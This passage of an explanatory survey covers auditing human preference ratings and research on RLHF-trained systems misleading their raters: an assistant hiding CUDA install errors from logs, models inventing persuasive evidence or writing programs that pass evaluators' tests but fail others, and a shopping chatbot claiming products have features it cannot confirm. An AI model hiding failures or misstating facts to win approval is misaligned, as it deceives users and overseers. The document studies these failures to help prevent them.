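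If the analyst sees only the AI's bookings, there must be at least four options to recover both sets of utilities. The analyst can then recover them except in special cases, but can't tell which set is the user's, because swapping $u$ with $v$ and $\alpha$ with $1-\alpha$ gives the same probabilities. The analyst can still measure how far the AI's preferences are from the user's. Telling the sets apart takes a further assumption, such as that the AI complies more than half the time.

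These results are mathematical and assume an AI that fits the model. A real AI might also change its ratios because it misread the menu, and the model would treat that change as a conflict of preferences. The model takes the user's choices as the standard and assumes that those choices follow the Boltzmann formula. If the user often overlooks hotel C, $u$ will give it a low value, and an AI that correctly books C for them will appear to be misaligned.

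## Checking human ratings before training on them

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings also treat people's choices as the standard, even when those choices are mistakes. They can check the ratings before training, but each check catches only some kinds of error.

### How much training still relies on human ratings

Developers usually pay people, often contractors or crowdworkers, to compare or score answers. Users also produce labels when they vote on answers to their own questions, as on Chatbot Arena. These users know what they wanted to find out, but nobody pays them to check whether the answer is right.

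AI companies still use such labels. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that it engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it also trains the models towards the values in a written constitution. Its card for Claude Opus 5 also has a section on crowd workers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the data used in the later stages of training, alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data. Google (2026) gives the same list in a summary of Gemini's training data. These statements don't show how much human ratings matter compared with AI feedback and tasks that a computer can check.

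Training can mix these sources, as it did for the openly documented model Tulu 3. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons for Tulu 3, and that the final stage of training used automatically checked tasks. That stage needed no new preference labels, but part of the training system started from a reward model fitted to earlier labels. Rating errors can therefore affect training after the stage that used the ratings, and an AI judge can pass on its own errors.

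### Raters who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether a rating expresses a preference. They place ratings on a scale from non-attitudes to settled preferences. Non-attitudes are answers people give when they have no opinion but have to respond. Settled preferences stay the same over time and across wordings. Constructed preferences fall between the two. People form them on the spot from whatever stands out, so a new wording can change the answer. Ratings that come from confusion about the task or careless reading form a separate category.

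A check for contradictory ratings covered two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful prompts are. Two ratings counted as contradictory if one person scored similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. The PRISM figure overstates the problem, because in more than half of the 136 pairs the chatbot answers were different and may have deserved different scores. Only 44 of the 136 pairs had the same prompt, answer and model.

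Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion and one as a real but unsettled preference. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer balanced or evasive.

These labels depend on the researchers' reading of the content, because the researchers had no record of what the raters were thinking. A rater who scored the greeting without reading it would leave the same data as a rater who had no opinion about it. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks. That makes it less likely that the contradictions come from people who never read anything, but they could still come from people who read most items and skip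 some.

PluriHarms offers a better clue, because the same people rated easy and hard pairs. The researchers judged the two prompts in each pair below equally harmful.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
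| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

If raters had guessed on a fixed share of items, large differences should have been about as common in the first pair as in the others. For the security prompts, individuals changed their scores in both directions while the averages hardly moved, which suggests that the question was hard or that raters' views were unsettled. For the reactor prompts, the version that mentions ignoring alarms scored 15 points higher on average. Some raters may not have recognised the other version as dangerous because they didn't know what boron does in a reactor. Inattention could still contribute, since even a rater who only glanced at the Goldman Sachs questions could see that they are harmless.

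A developer could separate these explanations by showing a rater both versions together, explaining what they have in common and asking for a new score. A rater who had misunderstood one version should then correct the score. A rater who is still torn may have stable views about accuracy and tone but no settled way to weigh them against each other. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking for separate scores on such qualities.

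### Whom filtering removes

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing highly inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Their more detailed results suggest smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the mean ratings of the more and less consistent halves of raters. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

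To compare verdicts, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. If the dataset has 150 prompts, 17 is about 11%, and the reported 18.6% roughly matches the two counts combined.

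Even the smaller effects matter, because the more consistent raters gave higher harm scores. Filtering therefore makes the labels stricter, and a chatbot trained on them would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

It is also doubtful that the filter removes the right people. It doesn't compare repeated ratings of the same item. For each rater and topic, it calculates

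$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the topic}}{\text{expected variance for random sets of the rater's scores}}.$$

But prompts on one topic can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose a topic contains three innocent questions about child safety and three dangerous requests. Paul scores all six at 90, so his variance is zero and he looks perfectly consistent. Rosa scores the innocent questions at 10 and the dangerous requests at 90, which gives a variance of 1,600. If random sets of her scores have a variance of 1,000, her ratio is 1.6, and she looks less consistent than chance. The filter would keep Paul and remove Rosa, although she read the prompts more carefully. Raters like Paul may also partly explain why "consistent" raters seem stricter.

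Age, education, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the variation in this measure, so a filter based on it seems unlikely to exclude one demographic group. But it would exclude many of the more permissive raters.

### Changes during a working session

The same rater may also judge differently after several hours of work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that long exposure to distressing material could make raters favour replies that offer immediate comfort. If many raters work under the same conditions, averaging their ratings will not remove this shift.

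In one of their illustrations, a fifth of labels come from affected raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. That raises its share of all votes by three points. If the share would otherwise have been 50%, the Bradley–Terry model now infers a reward gap of 0.12 where there was none. Training can magnify this. In the standard formula, the odds of producing the favoured reply are multiplied by

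$$e^{0.12/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of about 3.3.

In their audit framework, they suggest looking for such shifts with indirect measures, such as session length, the gaps between judgments and the recent share of distressing prompts. The detailed protocol, however, measures chatbots, by collecting at least five answers to each of 200 prompts and recording, among other things, how early and how often the answers affirm the user's feelings. The planned pilot would compare three versions of Tulu 3, whose new preference comparisons came from GPT-4o.

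Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested the framework on real rater labels, and they acknowledge that the pilot could not show whether raters' states caused any pattern it found. A company could test the idea more directly by randomly assigning some raters to see a comparison early in a session and others late.

### What each check can detect

One simple check is to repeat some items and see whether raters give the same answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. At 50 cents a rating, repeating 500 of 10,000 items adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. The main checks can reveal different errors.

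| Check | Inattention | Forgetting | False beliefs and wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Detects occasional lapses, but not a flaw the rater misses both times | Detects a fact the rater remembers only once | Misses errors the rater repeats |
| Swapped order | Detects a habit of choosing the first or second answer | Can detect that the rater forgot the first answer while reading the second | Misses errors that don't depend on order |
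| Questions with known answers | Detects it if the question contains the kind of flaw the rater overlooks | Detects it if the question needs the forgotten fact | Detects a false belief the question tests, but a wrong forecast only once the result is known |
| Time records | Detect ratings too quick for the rater to have read the answers | Miss it | Miss them |
| Pay tied to checks | Encourages careful reading | Encourages looking things up | Does little for raters who are sure they are right |

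A developer can't tell from a wrong answer to a test question which error caused it. As with Norma's reminder, the developer can supply the missing fact and see whether the rater says they had forgotten it, never knew it or hadn't noticed it.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares repeated items with expert checks. Expert checks work poorly when reasonable people disagree. Suppose careful raters and experts each choose answer A 60% of the time. A careful rater then agrees with an expert 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, while someone tossing a coin agrees 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that on three of four real datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked items per rater. Repeated items avoid this problem because each rater's answers are compared with one another, not with an expert's.

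Treating inconsistent answers as a sign of carelessness assumes that careful raters usually give the same answer when a question is repeated. The PluriHarms results cast doubt on that assumption for questions about harm. Using both repeated questions and test questions with clear answers can help distinguish careless raters from undecided ones.

| Rater | Gives the same answer to a repeated item | Answers a clear test question correctly |
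|---|---|---|
| Attends to 80% of items each time and guesses on the rest | 82% | 90% |
| Reads everything but is undecided on 36% of ordinary items | 82% | 100% |
| Always chooses the first answer | 100%, or 0% if the order is swapped | 50% |

A developer who checked raters only by repeating items would treat the first two alike and would rank the third above both unless the repeats swapped the order of the answers. Even then, a rater who always chose the longer answer would look perfectly consistent.

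### Golden questions and bonuses

Test questions with known answers are often called golden questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. To find candidates, they select the comparisons that an existing reward model predicts with the most certainty, which experts can then review. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched human choices for more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons with the most certain predictions.

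They tested golden questions with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Some raters received these questions, and others received obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to choose the first option. Passing the golden questions was a better sign of accuracy on the remaining items than passing the obvious checks, probably because a rater can spot an instruction without reading either answer carefully.

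The clearest questions tend to contain differences that are easy to see, so they are a poor test of whether a rater would notice a subtle error. If earlier raters regularly missed some kind of error, the reward model may also be confident in the wrong answer to questions that involve it, and a careful rater would then fail the test. Expert review matters most for those questions.

Companies can pay a bonus to raters who do well on the checks, for example $10 for answering at least 18 of 20 golden questions correctly.

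| Share of items the rater attends to | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 92% |
| 100% | 100% |

Raising attention from 80% to 90% earns the rater about $2.50 more on average, but raising it from 90% to 100% earns only 75 cents more. A rater who finds the last 10% of the work tiring may skip it. If the company instead paid $1 for each correct answer after the first ten, each of these increases would earn the rater about $1, and the most the company could pay would still be $10.

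Liu, Wang and colleagues prove a related result about the gap between what the company achieves and what it could achieve by observing attention directly. Using four times as many checks can reduce this gap to about a quarter of its size when pay is proportional to performance, but reduces it only to a little under half when pay depends on a single pass mark. Both schemes encourage people to do well on whatever the checks measure, so tying pay to easy questions gives them little reason to look for hidden errors.

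### When attention fails on the items that matter

Consider again the rater who attends to 80% of items and guesses on the rest. On questions with a clear correct answer, this rater is right 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of the time. A developer who knows this can correct the votes. If careful raters would choose the better answer with probability $p$, the expected share of votes for it is $0.8p + 0.1$, so

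$$p = \frac{\text{observed share} - 0.1}{0.8}.$$

This works if the rater's attention lapses at random across items, as in Liu, Wang and colleagues' model. But suppose 80 of 100 comparisons have an obvious difference and the other 20 contain a hidden false statement. The rater gets every obvious comparison right but never finds the false statements, so they guess on the other 20.

| Comparisons | Correct votes if lapses are random | After correction | Correct votes if the rater misses only hidden flaws | After correction |
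|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 with an obvious difference | 90% | 100% | 100% | 112.5% |
| 20 with a hidden false statement | 90% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| All 100 | 90% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The rater is right 90% of the time overall in both cases, and the correction raises that average to 100%. But in the second case, the correction leaves the accuracy figure for comparisons with false statements unchanged and raises the figure for the others to an impossible 112.5%, which could alert a developer who looked at the two groups separately. Taking golden questions only from the obvious comparisons would be worse, because the rater would pass them all and seem to need no correction.

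The correction can make the error worse. Suppose the answers with false statements read more fluently, so raters choose the accurate answer only 30% of the time. They are then right 86% of the time overall, so the developer would infer that they attend to 72% of items. Correcting for that rate lowers the accurate answer's share from 30% to 22%.

In Xing's terms, the attention multiplier varies between comparisons, so a single estimate of how often raters miss flaws cannot correct them all. A developer could plant different kinds of flaw in test questions and estimate how often raters miss each kind. If raters always miss a certain kind, their votes carry no information about it, and the developer needs new ratings from people who have been shown the flaw. Developers also cannot use planted flaws to check ratings of answers whose consequences nobody knows yet.

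## Training an AI on ratings of results the rater cannot see or foresee

In 2017, researchers used human ratings to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The raters watched videos and sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025) cite this in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* as an early example of a problem that gets worse as AI systems take on tasks people find hard to judge.

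When developers train an AI system on ratings, it produces more of whatever raters score highly. It can earn a higher score by improving the result or by making the rater believe that the result is better. A rater's mistakes can therefore change what the system does, whereas a shopper who overlooks the cheap peanuts doesn't cause the shop to hide them.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers cite a source that doesn't exist, and raters, who can't check sources, score these answers 0.5 higher than the rest. With a penalty strength of 0.1, as in the example of the comforting replies, training multiplies the odds of these answers by about 148 and raises their share from 1% to 60%. A developer who checked the answers before training would have found the problem in only 1 in 100.

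### Scoring a result from a partial record

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only a partial record of what an AI system did, such as a log. Let $G(s)$ be the true value of a run $s$, $O(s)$ the record it leaves, and $B(s' \mid O(s))$ the probability the rater gives to run $s'$ after seeing that record. The rater then scores the run at

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s').$$

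The rater compares runs by the Boltzmann formula, using these scores instead of the true values. Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so with unlimited comparisons it learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ up to a constant and trains the system to maximize average $G_{\text{obs}}$.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The assistant can add a command that keeps any error message from the CUDA installation out of the log. Suppose that success is worth 11 to the rater, stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a failure that appears in the log is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5.

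If the log includes the drivers but not CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped after the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation. A rater who thinks these are equally likely scores the run at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. A hidden failure therefore scores higher than one shown in the log. If the CUDA installation works half the time, the averages are as follows.

| What the assistant does | True value | Rater's score |
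|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −2 |

Training on these scores teaches the assistant to hide errors. Honest logging would score higher only if the rater put the chance of a hidden failure above 5/6, because at 5/6 the rater would score a silent log the same as a logged error.

A more suspicious rater can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the assistant should stop after the drivers. Trying and logging the result is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 on average. But if the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, stopping scores −4.4. The assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because even a logged failure scores higher than stopping.

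### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call hiding errors deceptive inflation and the pointless installation overjustification. To define them, they split the rater's error on each run into an overestimate and an underestimate:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\, G_{\text{obs}} - G), \qquad E^- = \max(0,\, G - G_{\text{obs}}).$$

They then compare the trained system with one that behaves in the way that is truly best.

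- Deceptive inflation means that the trained system has a higher average overestimate and a higher average score from the rater.
- Overjustification means that it has a lower average underestimate and a lower true value.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. Overjustification can leave the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who has an hour a week with a supervisor and spends all of it describing last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to plan the next steps.

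They prove that if the best behaviour by the rater's scores isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't get the top score, the system that training favours must show at least one of the two faults. This holds when each run always leaves the same record. The reason is that, averaging over runs,

$$\text{rater's score} = \text{true value} + E^+ - E^-.$$

The favoured system has a higher score but a lower true value than the best one, so it must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

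Both faults occur together in another of their examples, where the log shows nothing if the NumPy package installs successfully or if the assistant stops without trying to install it. Success is worth 6, stopping 1 and failure 0, and the installation works half the time. A rater who sees nothing in the log is 90% sure that the installation succeeded, so stopping scores 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5. Trying is worth 3 on average but scores only 2.75, so the assistant learns to stop without trying.

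The problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly about it. A rater who knew that the assistant always hides failed CUDA installations would treat every silent log as a failure. But raters would have to know the assistant's behavior before they saw the results, and keep up with every change training made to it.

### What developers can recover if they know the rater's beliefs

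If developers know what the rater believed, they can apply each score to the result the rater had in mind. In the robot hand example, they would learn that people value grasping the ball, not holding a hand in front of it. Lang and colleagues show that this method can still leave some values undetermined. Ratings reveal only averages over the rater's beliefs, so developers cannot detect a change in values that leaves all those averages the same.

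When CUDA installs successfully, for example, the log looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and rates the log 11, both could be worth 11, or success could be worth 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off. A system that learned the second pair of values would keep switching off error messages, even though the developers had modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

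In the NumPy example, nothing remains ambiguous. If a run's value is the sum of its steps, the rater's scores for other logs are enough to work out what success and stopping are each worth.

Lang and colleagues tested their method on four versions of these examples, with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all four. Their method, which accounts for the rater's beliefs, chose correctly in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck because the ratings left the values ambiguous. In the fourth, it still hid errors. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough mistake about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values.

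Real raters don't assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore assume that raters think in terms of features, such as whether an answer is correct or well laid out. The rater's score is

$$\sum_{\omega} \epsilon(\omega)\, R(\omega),$$

where $\epsilon(\omega)$ is how strongly the rater believes feature $\omega$ is present and $R(\omega)$ is how much they value it. Suppose a rater assumes that every well-laid-out answer is correct and every messy one is wrong. If the first kind scores 4 and the second 0, the developer learns only that the two features are worth 4 together. If the rater also scores one messy answer that they know to be correct, and gives it a 3, the developer can infer that correctness is worth 3 and layout 1. In general, no ambiguity remains if the rater's beliefs vary enough across the items to separate all the combinations of features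 that can occur.

Developers usually won't know a rater's exact features or beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a broader model can be enough if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true model allows, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they have not tried this.

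### Evaluators with a time limit

A rater who can see the whole result may still not have time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked people to judge the work of small language models before and after RLHF. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the model's argument for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

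| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

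Approval rose after RLHF, although the models' accuracy barely improved. The evaluators worked as hard as before, still using the full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on the programs. But the trained models invented more convincing evidence, and wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of but failed others. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct instead, accuracy improved and evaluators approved far fewer wrong answers.

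A later attempt to reproduce part of this study casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to identify the right answer. The reward model's input did not include the passage. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward can depend only on how convincing its answers sound.

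Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain models on the other two rewards.

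Wen and colleagues responded that limited information was part of the design, since real evaluators often can't check long texts. That is true of some rating work, and the original experiment shows what training can produce when neither the model nor its judge can find the answer. It is much weaker evidence about training where a model can also earn reward by being right. The programming result seems more reliable because the reward came from running the programs. But the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and a tight length limit may have encouraged dense programs that were hard to read.

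Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say that training on user feedback has already had this effect in commercial products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts a related problem from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. But flattery can win a high rating without hiding a result, so it needn't involve the errors that Lang and colleagues model.

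### Ratings before and after the outcome

Sometimes nobody could see the result because it hasn't happened yet. A customer who rates a shopping chatbot at the end of a conversation has to guess whether the product will be any good, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways to value such a conversation. If $z$ is the customer's state of mind afterwards and $U(s,z)$ is how well things will turn out for them when the facts are $s$, then

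$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\,[U(s,z)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}\,[U(s,z)].$$

The foresight value uses the customer's beliefs $b$, which the chatbot can change by what it tells them. The hindsight value uses the beliefs $w$ of a separate simulator that has no access to the conversation. The customer's beliefs still affect the hindsight value, but only through what the customer does.

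In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer makes a choice and gives a rating only after the consequences have been simulated. They tried it on chatbots that advised people about products, restaurants and online courses. Each customer had three options and one requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. The chatbot had information on eight features of each option, while the customer could see at most the prices.

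A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought something unsuitable got −1. For a suitable purchase, utility was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one gives a utility of 1, and buying the more expensive one gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, made the choice, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings for training. The table shows the results for one of the shopping chatbots, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

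| When the simulated customer rated the chatbot | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After seeing whether the purchase met the requirement | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell, and customers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one conversation, it said that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the information it had didn't include the resolution. Liang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with hindsight, and it recommended the $1,438 television, which did have 8K resolution. The restaurant and course chatbots showed the same pattern.

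*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared what one of these shopping chatbots told customers about the cheapest product before and after training on immediate ratings.

| Chatbot's information about the feature the customer wanted | Said the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

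The three cases were equally common, so the share of positive claims that the chatbot's information supported fell from 73% to 39%. Liang and colleagues also asked the chatbot multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability it assigned to each claim. They conclude that training made the chatbot's claims about the products less likely to reflect those probabilities, but did not make those probabilities much less accurate.

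A language model supplied the training ratings, so these results might not apply to human customers. Liang and colleagues compared the model's judgments with those of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The model chose the same chatbot as the majority in all ten, and 95% of its actions matched people's. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, because a model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all ten about 6% of the time.

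A second study gives better evidence, because people used the trained chatbots themselves. Liang and colleagues randomly assigned 200 participants to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings or one trained with hindsight. The participants chose what to ask and whether to buy, then rated the chatbot. After learning whether their purchase met the requirement, they rated the chatbot again, and those who had bought something could return it.

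| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The purchases were imaginary and each participant saw just one short scenario, but the difference in outcomes was large.

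### Whether a flawed simulation still helps

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome helps even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the chatbot can't influence those mistakes. To test this, they replaced the simulator with the much smaller model they were training as the chatbot. Utility was 0.12 with the small simulator, compared with 0.18 with the large one and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

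One would expect this if the simulator's mistakes are random. Suppose honest advice leads to a purchase worth 1 and false advice to one worth −1, and the simulator reports the opposite outcome 20% of the time. Honest advice then scores 0.6 on average and false advice −0.6. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.2, but honest advice still scores higher, as it would for any random error rate below 50%.

Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. Suppose the simulator always treats a television as having 8K resolution when the description doesn't mention resolution. Training would then reward the chatbot for steering customers towards televisions with descriptions that omit the resolution, since the simulator would count every such purchase as a success.

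The experiment with the smaller simulator doesn't rule this out. Shopping outcomes are also easy to simulate, because the simulator only has to determine whether a product has the required feature. Predicting the effects of medical or career advice would be much harder, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

### Comparing the remedies

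Simulated outcomes are one of several ways to make ratings depend less on what the rater can't see or foresee.

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate the outcome | A simulator that can predict results | Systematic errors in the simulation, and better options the user never learns about |
| Wait for the real outcome | Time, and harm to people who follow bad advice | Effects that come later still, and good advice that turned out badly by chance |
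| Help raters inspect the work | Expert time or special tools for each task | Flaws that raters can't recognise even when they look |
| Model the rater's beliefs | Evidence of what raters believed about each item | Values that the ratings can't separate |

Showing a customer the outcome of their choice doesn't reveal what the other options were like. In one case that Liang and colleagues report as a failure, a customer who couldn't see prices wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it and its racks did adjust, so the outcome didn't reveal that the other model would have saved them $180. Liang and colleagues also tried showing customers what all three options were like, which would reveal the saving, and satisfaction then matched utility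 more closely.

Waiting for the real outcome avoids errors in the simulation, but the wait may need to be long. If a decision brings benefits every month, and each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, a rating after 12 months still misses about a quarter of the total value. By then, forgetting and the peak-end rule may also distort the rating.

Inspection is the most direct remedy when the evidence exists but the rater hasn't seen it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few expensive ratings, from people who see everything, with many cheap ones. The CUDA example shows how many of the expensive ratings a developer might need. If inspectors choose silent logs at random and give hidden failures their true value of −5, they have to examine more than two thirds of the silent logs before honest logging scores higher. If they also deduct another 37 points for each hidden failure they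 find, examining just over 5% is enough.

That calculation assumes inspectors always find the failure. A rater who reads 200 lines of a 10,000-line log at random has only a 2% chance of seeing the one line that reveals it, and the extra penalty would then have to exceed 97 points. With penalties that large, an honest assistant that inspectors sometimes accuse by mistake will learn to spend its effort avoiding suspicion, which is overjustification again.

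AI tools could help raters find the right line, for example by criticising the work, breaking it into smaller parts, writing tests or arguing for opposite verdicts. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had mostly not tested such tools on subtle, misleading errors. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the AI about what it did. The answers help only if they are honest, and training on ratings can reward dishonest ones.

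Modelling the rater's beliefs requires no change to the rating task, but it has the least practical evidence. It has so far succeeded only in small simulations where the researchers knew exactly what the rater believed. Rating in hindsight has much better support for advice whose results soon become clear. Developers will probably have to pay for inspection when a task is long and its flaws are hard to find in the record.
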